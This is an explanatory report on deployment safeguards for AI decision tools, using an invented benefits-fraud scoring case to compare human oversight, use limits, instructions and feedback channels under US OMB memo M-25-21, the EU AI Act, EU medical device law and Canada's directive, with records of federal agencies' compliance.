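# Deployment safeguards for AI tools: human oversight, use limits, user instructions and feedback channels

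## What deployment safeguards are and what each one does

Deployment safeguards are measures an organisation sets up before an AI tool goes live, to prevent, catch or repair harm from its use. There are four main kinds. Use limits restrict who may use the tool, for what, and under what conditions. Instructions for use tell people how to operate it and where it tends to go wrong. Human oversight assigns someone to watch the tool and step in when an output is wrong or harmful. Feedback channels let people report problems. Hospitals, police forces, benefit agencies and software firms rely on some mix of these, because even an accurate tool gets some cases wrong, and the people who built it are rarely present when it does.

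An invented example helps show how the safeguards differ. A software company sells a city's benefits agency a program that ranks housing-benefit claims for fraud checks. Each night the program scores every open claim from 0 to 100, based on how closely it resembles past fraud cases. In the morning a fraud officer works through the list, starting with the highest score. When the officer opens an investigation, the agency stops paying the claimant until the investigation closes. One claimant, who has done nothing wrong, is a cleaner who works shifts for three employers. Her wages vary from month to month, as wages often did in past fraud cases, so the program gives her claim a score of 91.

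### Who is involved

The software company is the provider, the organisation that develops an AI tool or puts it on the market. The agency is the deployer, the organisation that uses the tool in its own work. Both terms come from the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*, an agency is also a provider if it has a tool built for it and puts it into service under its own name.

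The fraud officer is the user, in the everyday sense of the person operating the program. Early drafts of the Act used "user" for what the final text calls the deployer, so older commentary may too. The reviewer is the person the agency assigns to check the program's output, and can reject or change it. Here that is a senior officer who must sign off each investigation before payments stop. The cleaner is the affected person. She has never seen the program and may not know it exists.

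One person can hold two of these roles. The human oversight framework *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and also overrides its mistakes. In a short-staffed benefits office, the fraud officer and the reviewer could easily be the same person.

### What each safeguard does

A use limit for the benefits program might allow staff to use scores to rank claims for closer review but forbid them to refuse a claim because of its score. The provider can write that limit into the contract, or can build the program with no link to the payment system, so that a score alone cannot stop a payment. Limits start from the tool's intended purpose, which under the Act is the use the provider intends, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The limit therefore often appears in the same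 document as the instructions. The Act calls predictable departures from the intended purpose "reasonably foreseeable misuse". At the agency, this might be a caseworker who uses the fraud list to decide whose claim to process last. Such misuse can be deliberate or accidental, according to a note in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards bodies.

Instructions explain how to use the tool within its limits. The benefits manual might explain that a score of 90 means a case looks a lot like past fraud, not that it is 90% likely to be fraud. It might also tell officers to check the payslips of anyone with several employers before opening an investigation.

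Human oversight applies once there is an output to check. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, defines it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. In the cleaner's case, that person is the senior officer who opens her file, sees three sets of payslips that add up, and refuses to sign. Gaube and colleagues add that oversight has to be deliberate, with someone assigned to the role and trained for it. They distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from slower kinds, such as a developer watching for a decline in accuracy over many cases and retraining the model.

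Feedback channels let people report errors that the other safeguards missed. The cleaner might phone to complain, or an officer might notice that half of this month's false alarms involved shift workers and tell the provider. Feedback is the only one of the four safeguards that the affected person can start herself.

| Safeguard | When it acts | Who must act | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
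| Use limit | Before use, or when someone attempts a forbidden use | The provider or deployer who sets it; also the user, if the limit exists only in writing | Somebody foresaw the misuse |
| Instructions for use | While the user works | The user | The user has read them, remembers them and has time to follow them |
| Human oversight | After the output, ideally before it takes effect | The reviewer | The error is visible, and the reviewer has the time and authority to act on it |
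| Feedback channel | After something has gone wrong | Whoever notices, then whoever receives the report | The person harmed can tell that something went wrong, and somebody reads the report |

Apart from a use limit built into the software, everything in the table depends on somebody paying attention on an ordinary working day.

### Two cases that test the boundaries

Suppose the provider's manual contains the sentence "Do not use without human review." This is a use limit because it rules out fully automatic use, an instruction because it sits in a manual and has no effect until someone reads it, and an oversight rule because it requires a person to review. An agency can satisfy it as one kind of safeguard and fail it as another. If the software blocks every investigation until a reviewer clicks "approve", the use limit holds even when the reviewer clicks without opening the file, although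 no real oversight has taken place. If the agency circulates the manual but assigns nobody to review, staff have their instruction but there is no oversight.

The EU AI Act contains a real, more detailed rule of this type for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces). Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt from the two-person requirement where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

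The second case is a button marked "Report this answer" beside each score. An officer who presses it sends the provider a message, and the provider may correct the model some months later. This is feedback rather than an appeal, because nobody who receives the message has to look at the cleaner's case again, and her payments stay stopped in the meantime. An appeal lets the affected person contest one decision and obliges someone to decide it again. The cleaner cannot press the button, since she never sees the screen. To appeal, she first needs an explanation, and the EDPS holds that deployers must give people one good enough to "understand, review, and challenge" the decision. Appeals can also serve as feedback, but only if someone at the agency counts them and passes the number on to the provider, who could learn a great deal about the model from three hundred successful appeals by shift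 workers.

### Remove, guard, warn

Safety engineers had settled on an order of preference for protections long before AI tools arrived. They first try to remove the hazard. If they can't, they guard against it, and they warn people about any remaining danger. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards, lists these steps as inherently safe design, guards and protective devices, and information for users. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) applies the same ranking to advanced AI models.

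The order largely reflects how people behave. ISO (2003), a machinery standard, notes that protection built into a machine's design is likely to keep working, whereas guards may fail or people may bypass them, and people may not follow the information they get. The CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, US guidance on workplace hazards, has five levels instead of three but uses similar reasoning. The top levels (eliminating the hazard, substituting something safer, and engineering controls such as barriers) work "without significant human interaction", while the bottom levels (work rules and protective equipment) need continuing effort from workers and their supervisors.

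At the benefits agency, the hazard is that a false alarm cuts off someone's rent money. The agency could remove this hazard by continuing to pay people while it investigates them. The score would be just as wrong, but the cleaner would lose an afternoon to paperwork and keep her flat. However, the agency would also pay some real fraudsters for longer. Software that refuses to score anyone with more than one employer would be a guard, and the line in the manual about payslips would be a warning.

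The European Commission's text of *Article 9* follows the same sequence for high-risk AI systems, which face the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. Under paragraph 5, providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as "technically feasible". They must then, where appropriate, add mitigation and control measures for risks they cannot eliminate. Finally, they must give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The Commission's original draft, reprinted in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023), had asked providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" in the first step. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022), a legal commentary on the draft, notes the resemblance to Guide 51 and gives the example of a language model that produces toxic text. The provider first fine-tunes the model (trains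 it further to change its behaviour) and adds a safety filter if that is not enough. It also informs users and, where appropriate, trains them.

It is less clear whether the order is binding. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017) contains nearly the same three steps but requires manufacturers to take them "in the following order of priority". Article 9(5) has no such wording, and the German engineering association VDE concludes in its *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026) that the article sets no priority at all. That seems a little too strong, because the second step covers only risks that providers cannot eliminate, so a provider who adds a filter without first considering the design has skipped a step. But no similar wording in the article makes information the last step. The draft standard from CEN-CENELEC does have a clause on the "hierarchy of risk control", in which,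 according to VDE, user information and training are the last resort. The German version of that draft, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was open for public comment until 11 November 2026. The legal duties are not yet in force either, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives 2 December 2027 as the earliest date for the high-risk requirements on oversight.

Human oversight is hard to place in this order because the reviewer stands between the output and the harm, as a guard does, but the protection depends on sustained effort, as it does with work rules. That dependence is why work rules are near the bottom of the CDC list. Article 14 directs oversight in particular at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied, and the EDPS warns that it should "complement, not compensate for" a system's weaknesses. An agency that relies only on reviewers to catch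 false alarms has skipped the better options.

Feedback supplies the evidence for returning to the first of the three steps, though it is not a step itself. Article 9(2) requires providers to evaluate risks identified through post-market monitoring, the Act's name for collecting and reviewing experience with a tool after its release.

### Why safeguards fail together

Most organisations use several safeguards at once, on the theory that one will catch what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth. It is often pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this approach depends on safeguards failing in different circumstances. Ten protections that each fail one time in ten will all fail at once only one time in ten billion if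 their failures are independent. If they all fail in exactly the same circumstances, they will all fail at once one time in ten, which is no better than a single protection.

Real safeguards fall somewhere in between. Two of the benefits agency's safeguards are the instruction to look at payslips and the sign-off before payments stop. Suppose each fails for 20% of wrongly flagged claimants (an invented figure). If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of these claimants, or 40 in every 1,000.

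Now suppose that one employee does both jobs and is rushed one day in five. Each safeguard fails 80% of the time on a rushed day and 5% on a calm day. Each still fails 20% of the time overall (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05), so a manager who measured them one at a time would see nothing odd. But both safeguards now fail for 13% of claimants (0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.05²), or 130 in every 1,000, more than three times as many. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that an employee who has just skipped the payslips is no more likely than usual to miss the error at sign-off.

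This is a common-cause failure. The standard example is the Fukushima nuclear plant, where one tsunami disabled the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries (*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, 2024). Poland's public employment service is an example closer to the benefits agency. Between 2014 and 2019, it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support, and advisers had the authority to override it. The EDPS describes advisers with too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, some of whom had managers who discouraged or prohibited overrides. Better guidelines alone would not have reduced the advisers' workload.

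A shared document can cause the same trouble. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to use a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions and to monitor it on the basis of those instructions. If the manual for the benefits program leaves out the problem with irregular wages, the officer will not check payslips, the reviewer will not know to look for them, and whoever monitors the program will have no reason to count shift workers.

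Adding more checkers of the same kind helps less than one might expect. The computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes in the same hard places. The paper also cites work by Nogueira and colleagues on AI-written code, in which a majority vote among five programs from different models brought less than half the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed. Two reviewers with the same training and the same daily target probably wouldn't do much better. Each may also assume the other is doing the checking, a risk Gaube and colleagues identified when they mapped the oversight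 of a hiring tool with two designated overseers.

At Fukushima, the owner could have waterproofed some of the backup equipment or moved it to higher ground. An office can likewise arrange its safeguards so that no single bad day, manual or target weakens all of them. For example, the benefits agency's system could write to the cleaner as soon as her payments stop, giving the reason and the phone number of a team that does not work from the fraud list. She knows about her three jobs, so she could spot a mistake about them even if the officer had no time to read her payslips.

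## What the rules require before launch

The benefits agency's location determines whether it must set up any of these safeguards before it launches its program. A US federal agency would follow a White House memo whose deadline passed in April 2026. An agency in the EU would face a longer, more specific list of duties under the AI Act, but most of them start in December 2027 or later.

### The seven US practices

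*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which officials usually call M-25-21, set out seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. This federal category covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises how federal agencies run. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they follow the practices, and they must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply. The requirements do not cover national security systems or the intelligence agencies, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice or exempt a small pilot. The invented benefits agency belongs to a city, so the memo would not bind it, but we can suppose for now that it is federal.

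The first practice is pre-deployment testing. Before launch, the agency must have tested the program and prepared a plan for reducing its risks, and both must reflect the results expected in real use. An agency that cannot see the vendor's code, model or data must either send the program queries and examine the answers, or give the vendor evaluation data and have it test its own product and return the results. The memo sets no minimum score, so an agency could meet this requirement even if the fraud program wrongly flagged one honest claimant in five, provided it had run the test and written the plan.

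The second practice, the AI impact assessment, is the most detailed, and the agency must finish it before deployment. The agency records the tool's intended purpose and its expected benefit compared with the existing process. For the fraud program, the baseline might be the share of investigations that found fraud when officers picked the cases themselves. The assessment also covers the costs, the quality of the data, the likely effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and a schedule for reassessing the tool. An independent reviewer from inside the agency, who took no part in developing the tool, then looks for gaps. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the official who accepts the risk and signs.

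Only the reviewer and the signing official have the job of questioning a launch, and the memo gives them little support in doing it. The reviewer can comment but has no stated power to stop the launch, and may well report to the same manager as the developers. Vought tells agencies to place risk acceptance "at the lowest appropriate level" and encourages them to choose signing officials who answer for the results of the work the tool supports. At the benefits agency, that could be the head of fraud investigations, who knows the work best but also has the most to gain from a launch. Still, requiring a signature establishes who is responsible for the decision before anything has gone wrong, when that is much easier to do.

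The third practice, monitoring, happens after launch, but agencies must have a plan for it by launch day. The monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system, and changes in its data or setting, such as a sudden rise in claims from delivery riders with irregular incomes. Agencies must carry out tests and periodic human review "where feasible", but they decide how often to do so and what to measure.

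The fourth practice is training. By launch day, the fraud officers must know how to interpret a score, act on it and manage the risks. The training should be specific to the system and to how the agency uses it, so a general course on AI would not be enough. The agency must also assess its operators, but the memo contains no standard they have to reach, and the agency decides how often to repeat the training.

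Under the fifth practice, agencies must ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases". The practice doesn't specify whether a person must approve every output, check a sample, or only be able to switch the program off. Agencies must also have a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only when this is practicable and consistent with how they already work. A footnote gives a reasonable ground for some of this leeway, which is that an automated safety mechanism may have to act before a person could approve it. A benefits office rarely has to act that quickly, so the sign-off it already requires could serve as its fail-safe, provided that payments continue when the reviewer is ill or the queue is too long.

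The sixth practice, remedies or appeals, requires agencies to offer anyone harmed by a decision made with AI a timely review by a person and a way to contest the result, "when appropriate". An agency may extend an existing appeals process, so on launch day it needs a working process and staff who know that it covers decisions made with the program. The memo does not define "timely". More seriously, none of the seven practices requires the agency to tell people that it used AI, so the cleaner could appeal without ever hearing about the score of 91.

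The last practice requires the agency to give end users and the public a way to submit feedback on the tool, where appropriate, and to consider that feedback in its decisions about the tool. The rules recommend, but do not require, specific methods such as usability tests, requests for public comment, surveys after a transaction, and hearings. These are decent ways to collect opinions about a service, but they would not be much use to an officer who has just seen the tenth false alarm about a shift worker and wants the problem fixed that day.

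A later memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), does require agencies to give staff a way to report faults, but only for outputs from large language models that violate the administration's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to set up this process. The memo lapses after two years unless OMB's director extends it.

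The seven practices largely omit use limits and instructions for use. The agency must record the intended purpose in its impact assessment, and Vought encourages agencies to document the capabilities, limitations and intended use of the AI they buy. But an agency could follow all seven practices without listing forbidden uses. The cleaner also could not sue over a breach of the memo itself, because a footnote rules out any rights or obligations for the public.

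### How the EU splits the duties

M-25-21 puts every duty on the agency and binds the vendor only through its contract with the agency. The AI Act gives the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system separate duties. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the current wording.

The provider starts with the risk management system in Article 9. It identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the AI system as intended. It then estimates the severity of these risks and of those from foreseeable misuse, and takes measures against them. The provider must repeat this process for as long as the AI system is in service, adding any risks found through monitoring. It must also consider how the Act's requirements interact, which ought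 to reveal the problem of the shared manual.

Article 9 is stricter about testing than the US memo. Providers must test before they put the system on the market or into service, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The provider of the fraud program, for example, would have to write down the highest rate of false alarms it will accept and could not quietly raise the figure after seeing the results, but it would still choose the figure itself. The risk that remains after all the measures has to be one that "is judged to be acceptable", and Article 9 does not specify who judges this or how much risk is too much.

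The provider must also supply instructions for use (Article 13) and design the system so that people can oversee it effectively (Article 14). The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. In the fraud program, it might build a screen that shows a claimant's payslips next to the score and have the deployer set a minimum of twenty minutes per file.

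The deployer then has to find those twenty minutes. Under Article 26, it must use the system according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act puts no number on "support", and the deployer remains free to organise its own staff. Several other duties need some preparation before launch:

- The deployer must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose.
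- It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them.
- It must suspend the system, and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, if it has reason to think that even correct use presents a serious enough risk.
- An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace.
- A public authority must check that the system is in the EU's database and must not use it if it is missing.
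- A deployer that uses a stand-alone high-risk system to make or support decisions about people must tell them so.

Under the final duty, the cleaner would know that a program had played a part in her case, which the US practices do not ensure.

Dividing the duties between provider and deployer makes practical sense, because the provider knows how the model behaves and the deployer knows how many files each officer handles. But good oversight needs both kinds of knowledge. A provider might design a careful review screen for an officer with ten files a day, and an agency might then give the officer sixty. Each could blame the other. The clearest remedy in the text is the deployer's duty to monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the provider, but that duty applies only after launch.

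Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An agency that used a general-purpose chatbot to rank benefit claims would probably fall into the last group and have to do the Article 9 work itself. The chatbot's maker would normally have to help by providing documentation, information about known failure modes, and technical access. The maker has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one, and the agency would then have to meet a provider's duties without knowing the model as well as its maker does.

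Article 27 also requires certain deployers to complete a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first use. They include public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The deployer must describe where the system fits into its work, how long and how often it will use the system, which groups of people are likely to be affected, and what specific harm they might suffer. It must also describe its oversight measures and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The benefits agency should list shift workers among the affected groups, which may prompt someone to check their payslips.

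The agency must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The authority does not have to approve the assessment and might not read it. The agency needs neither an independent reviewer nor a signature from the person accepting the risk, whereas in the US a second person inside the agency reads the assessment. In 2026 the EU also reduced the paperwork by letting deployers cross-refer to, or copy from, the data protection impact assessment that they already have to carry out for risky uses of personal data.

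### When the EU duties begin

The high-risk duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than a month before, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The final text delays Articles 6 to 27, except for one paragraph about guidelines. These articles now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, which the Act lists by use in Annex III, including tools for hiring and public benefits. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

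A system already on the market before the relevant date stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly, which gives providers a fairly obvious reason to launch early. One early sale is enough to cover later copies of the same model, so an employer could buy an unchanged hiring tool in 2029 without the high-risk duties applying. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. If the benefits agency launched its program in November 2027, it could run it for more than two and a half years before the Act obliged it to assign a competent reviewer.

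Some duties in the AI Act already apply, whatever a tool's risk category. Since February 2025, providers and deployers have had a duty concerning "AI literacy", meaning their staff's understanding of the AI they work with. The 2026 regulation softened this duty, so organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy but do not have to guarantee any particular level. For now, a US agency has a more specific training duty for a high-impact tool than its European counterpart has under the Act.

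The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on AI*, a guide by the law firm COBALT. They cover deepfakes and systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots. Providers of systems that generate synthetic content had until 2 December 2026 to meet the duty to mark their output if those systems were on the market before 2 August, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. These duties don't help the cleaner, who never interacts with the fraud program.

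The newest duty is part of a ban that has applied since 2 December 2026. Nobody may put on the EU market a system intended to generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems with other purposes if they can foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against it. Those safeguards must also correct misuse that people observe or report. Examples in the regulation's preamble include usage restrictions, output filters and procedures for acting on reports. Whether an ordinary image generator is legal can therefore now depend on its use limits and a working feedback channel.

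The Act's articles on post-market monitoring, serious incidents and the right to an explanation have not been postponed. But they concern high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems is on hold, so they have little to apply to yet.

### Medical devices and Canada

Medical software in the EU already has to meet many of these requirements under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. Before selling a program that looks for strokes on brain scans, for example, the manufacturer must define the program's intended purpose, evaluate it clinically and write instructions for use. It must also have a system for collecting reports of problems after the sale. For most diagnostic software, a notified body (an outside organisation officially authorised to assess products) checks this work first. These duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, and the regulation has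 much less to do with whether hospitals give their radiologists time to disagree with the software.

From August 2028, the AI Act will fill part of that gap by requiring hospitals that use high-risk diagnostic software to assign competent people to oversee it. The manufacturer will not need a separate approval under the Act, because the assessment under medical device law will also cover the Act's requirements. The Commission may trim those requirements where device law already gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. In 2026, lawmakers moved machinery almost entirely out of the Act and into its own sector's rules, but they kept medical devices in. The fundamental-rights assessment in Article 27 applies only to stand-alone systems, so a public hospital would not need one for software that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device.

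Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which dates from 2019 and was amended in June 2025, applies to federal departments. Before a system goes into production, the department must complete a long questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the results. The answers place the system on one of four impact levels, and higher levels require stronger safeguards. From the second level up, the department must have a qualified expert review the system and publish at least a summary of the review. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. Departments must also give notice that a decision will involve automation, explain the decision afterwards, and tell people how they can challenge it.

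The Canadian rule is clearer than M-25-21 about when a person has to decide, and publication lets outsiders see what a department expected of its system. But the department fills in the questionnaire itself, so an optimistic answer could lower the level and reduce the safeguards required.

| Safeguard | M-25-21 (US agencies) | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | EU medical device law | Canada's directive |
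|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Yes, with no pass mark | Yes, against thresholds the provider sets in advance | Clinical evaluation | Yes |
| Impact assessment | Yes, signed by the official who accepts the risk | Public bodies and some private deployers | No equivalent for fundamental rights | Yes, with published results |
| Independent check | Reviewer inside the agency | Outside body for many regulated products and some biometric systems | Outside body for most diagnostic software | Expert review from level two |
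| Use limit | Intended purpose recorded only | Deployer must follow the instructions | Manufacturer defines the intended purpose | New assessment if the scope changes |
| Instructions or training | Operator training | Both | Instructions | Staff training |
| Human oversight | "Suitable" oversight, fail-safe when practicable | Provider designs it, deployer staffs it | Few duties for the hospital | Person makes the final decision at levels three and four |
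| Notice to affected people | Not among the seven practices | Yes, for stand-alone systems that help decide about people | No general duty | Yes |
| Feedback and appeals | Both, "where" or "when appropriate" | Risk and incident reports; complaint arrangements in the impact assessment | Incident reports | People must learn how to challenge a decision |
| In force | Deadline was 3 April 2026 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Since May 2021 | Yes |

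## Which tools must have safeguards, and whether agencies complied

Most of these duties apply only to tools in a particular class, called "high-impact" in the US and "high-risk" in the EU. If a federal agency decides that its fraud program is outside the class, M-25-21 does not require the agency to test the program, train the officers or offer an appeal. Classifying a tool is therefore a decision about safety, and the agency that wants to use the tool (in the US) or the provider that wants to sell it (in the EU) often makes that decision before anyone has tested the tool.

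### What counts as a "principal basis"

The test in Vought's memo is whether an agency relies on an output as "a principal basis" for a decision that has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety. Officials can often judge the effect easily, since losing rent money, for example, is clearly significant. Judging how heavily a decision depends on the output is harder because the memo gives no way to measure it. The word "a" implies that the agency can also rely on other evidence, but the memo doesn't specify how much the output must contribute to the decision.

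The memo also lists fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and detecting fraud against government services, the last of which would cover the benefits program. An official can overturn the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a use doesn't meet the definition, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons. The presumption is weaker than it looks because the list only covers AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision.

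The fraud program only ranks files, so the agency could argue that the officer makes the decision after reading the file. Whether this is convincing depends on how many files the officers can read. If they can check 100 of 2,000 open claims each month (invented figures), choosing at random would give the cleaner a 5% chance of a check. Her score of 91 makes a check almost certain, and her payments stop if it leads to an investigation. If the officers could check all 2,000, the ranking would only affect when they reached her file, and the agency would have a better case.

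The answer also depends on which decision the official considers. The score may have little effect on the final finding of fraud but a large effect on whether an investigation opens. An agency that considers only the final finding could conclude in good faith that the program is not high-impact and overlook the opening of the investigation, which stops the cleaner's rent money.

Suppose the agency buys a second program that condenses each sixty-page claim file into half a page, without giving a score or recommendation. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes summarising a lengthy report among the everyday uses that agencies may report collectively, unless they determine that a particular use is high-impact. But an officer with a long queue might read only the summary. If it mentions the cleaner's irregular wages but omits her three employers, the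 officer won't know why her wages are irregular.

Agencies have classified tools of this kind differently. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) listed "Summarization of Clinical Data" as high-impact, according to Government Executive (2026). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decided that ELITE was not high-impact. ELITE, made by the software company Palantir, helps deportation officers extract information from criminal records and warrants. The government technology news site FedScoop quotes the department's reason in *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). DHS said the tool's outputs are "limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for any decision. An address doesn't settle whether the government should deport someone, but it presumably affects where officers go. Vought's memo recognises that AI can create risks when it "merely informs"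 a decision, but doesn't require the seven practices in that case.

### The EU test and the human reviewer

Under the AI Act, a stand-alone system is normally high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, however much weight its output carries in a particular office. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, leave the assessment to the provider, under the supervision of national authorities. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its sales material promotes them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

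In the draft, the Commission holds that adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because it cannot change what the system is intended to do, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that Article 14 already requires human oversight for all high-risk systems. If adding a reviewer took a system out of the class, any provider that complied with Article 14 would escape the rest of the rules.

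Vought likewise allows a use to be found high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". But human review can still affect the finding under the "principal basis" test, because an agency can claim that the officer's judgement is the principal basis for a decision and the score only supports it. DHS relied heavily on this kind of reasoning. In January 2026 it listed 51 active uses as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. FedScoop found that DHS justified most of the 46 by saying the AI played a supporting role.

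The EU also allows exemptions, though narrower ones. Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system in Annex III if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of completed human work, detect patterns in decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepare material for an assessment. The reviewer's role can help show that a system meets one of these conditions. The law firm Freshfields gives sorting documents into predefined categories as an example of a narrow procedural task. Another firm, Cuatrecasas, says the Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly and wants no exemption for a system that is part of a larger one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. Article 6(3) also bars providers from exempting any system in Annex III that profiles people.

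If the fraud program falls within the Annex III entry on public benefits, it would therefore probably be high-risk in the EU even with two reviewers, because scoring people by their resemblance to past fraudsters looks like profiling. The summarising program has a better chance of an exemption as preparatory work, but it might lose that chance if the provider sold both programs as one system.

### Narrow coverage, pilots and waivers

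There is a reasonable case for requiring safeguards on only a small class of tools. OMB's list of everyday uses includes booking travel and cataloguing items in a storeroom, and independently reviewing each one would take time from staff with AI expertise, who are already scarce. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted only 160 federal job listings since the start of 2025 for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise. Those staff are more useful reviewing tools like the program the VA is developing to predict suicide attempts (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Brookings also found that a risk-averse culture was slowing adoption, and that technologists who had successfully expanded pilots valued explicit permission to experiment. Delay can also harm people if a tool would have shortened their wait for benefits.

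Pilots are exempt from the seven practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still let people who interact with the tool opt out when possible, and apply the practices "where practicable". The exemption makes sense because a small trial is often the only way to get realistic evidence before a full launch. But the memo sets no maximum size or length, so a pilot can grow into ordinary use without anyone deciding that it should.

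The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular tool only after determining in writing that following it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, and must certify each year that the waiver is still valid.

Critics object mainly to the test. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow, called it "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. In the same article, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, argued that the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She said high-impact AI usually informs a person, so it can be very hard to tell whether its output is a principal basis for a decision. She thought it would be much easier to ask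 whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

The Biden administration's 2024 memo also used "principal basis" to define AI that affects people's rights, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) concluded that the set of covered AI "remains largely consistent" between the two memos, although election systems and many education tools are no longer on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. Agencies' annual inventories of their AI uses mostly support this conclusion. Among the uses with the older risk labels that Brookings could match between 2024 and 2025, 175 (about 85%) became high-impact and 32 were downgraded, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a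 decision.

Friedler's question would be easier to answer, but it would also cover the summarising program and many search tools, and so require much of the paperwork that the narrow test avoids. A less burdensome improvement would be to require agencies to name the decision they considered whenever they reject the high-impact label. The benefits agency would then have to state whether it had considered the finding of fraud or the opening of an investigation.

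### The record around the April 2026 deadline

The inventories are the main public evidence of whether agencies complied, but they mostly record whether agencies say they took each required step. OMB's form has nine fields about safeguards, eight of them multiple choice, and agencies must complete them only for fully deployed high-impact uses. The form asks whether an agency has tested a tool but has no field for the result, so a tool that is wrong once in twenty cases could have the same "yes" as one that is wrong once in 10,000. An empty field is also hard to interpret, because staff may have done the work without reporting it.

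Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before. They classed 445 of these, or 12%, as high-impact, including 215 at the VA. Another 110 were presumed high-impact, but agencies determined that they were not. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

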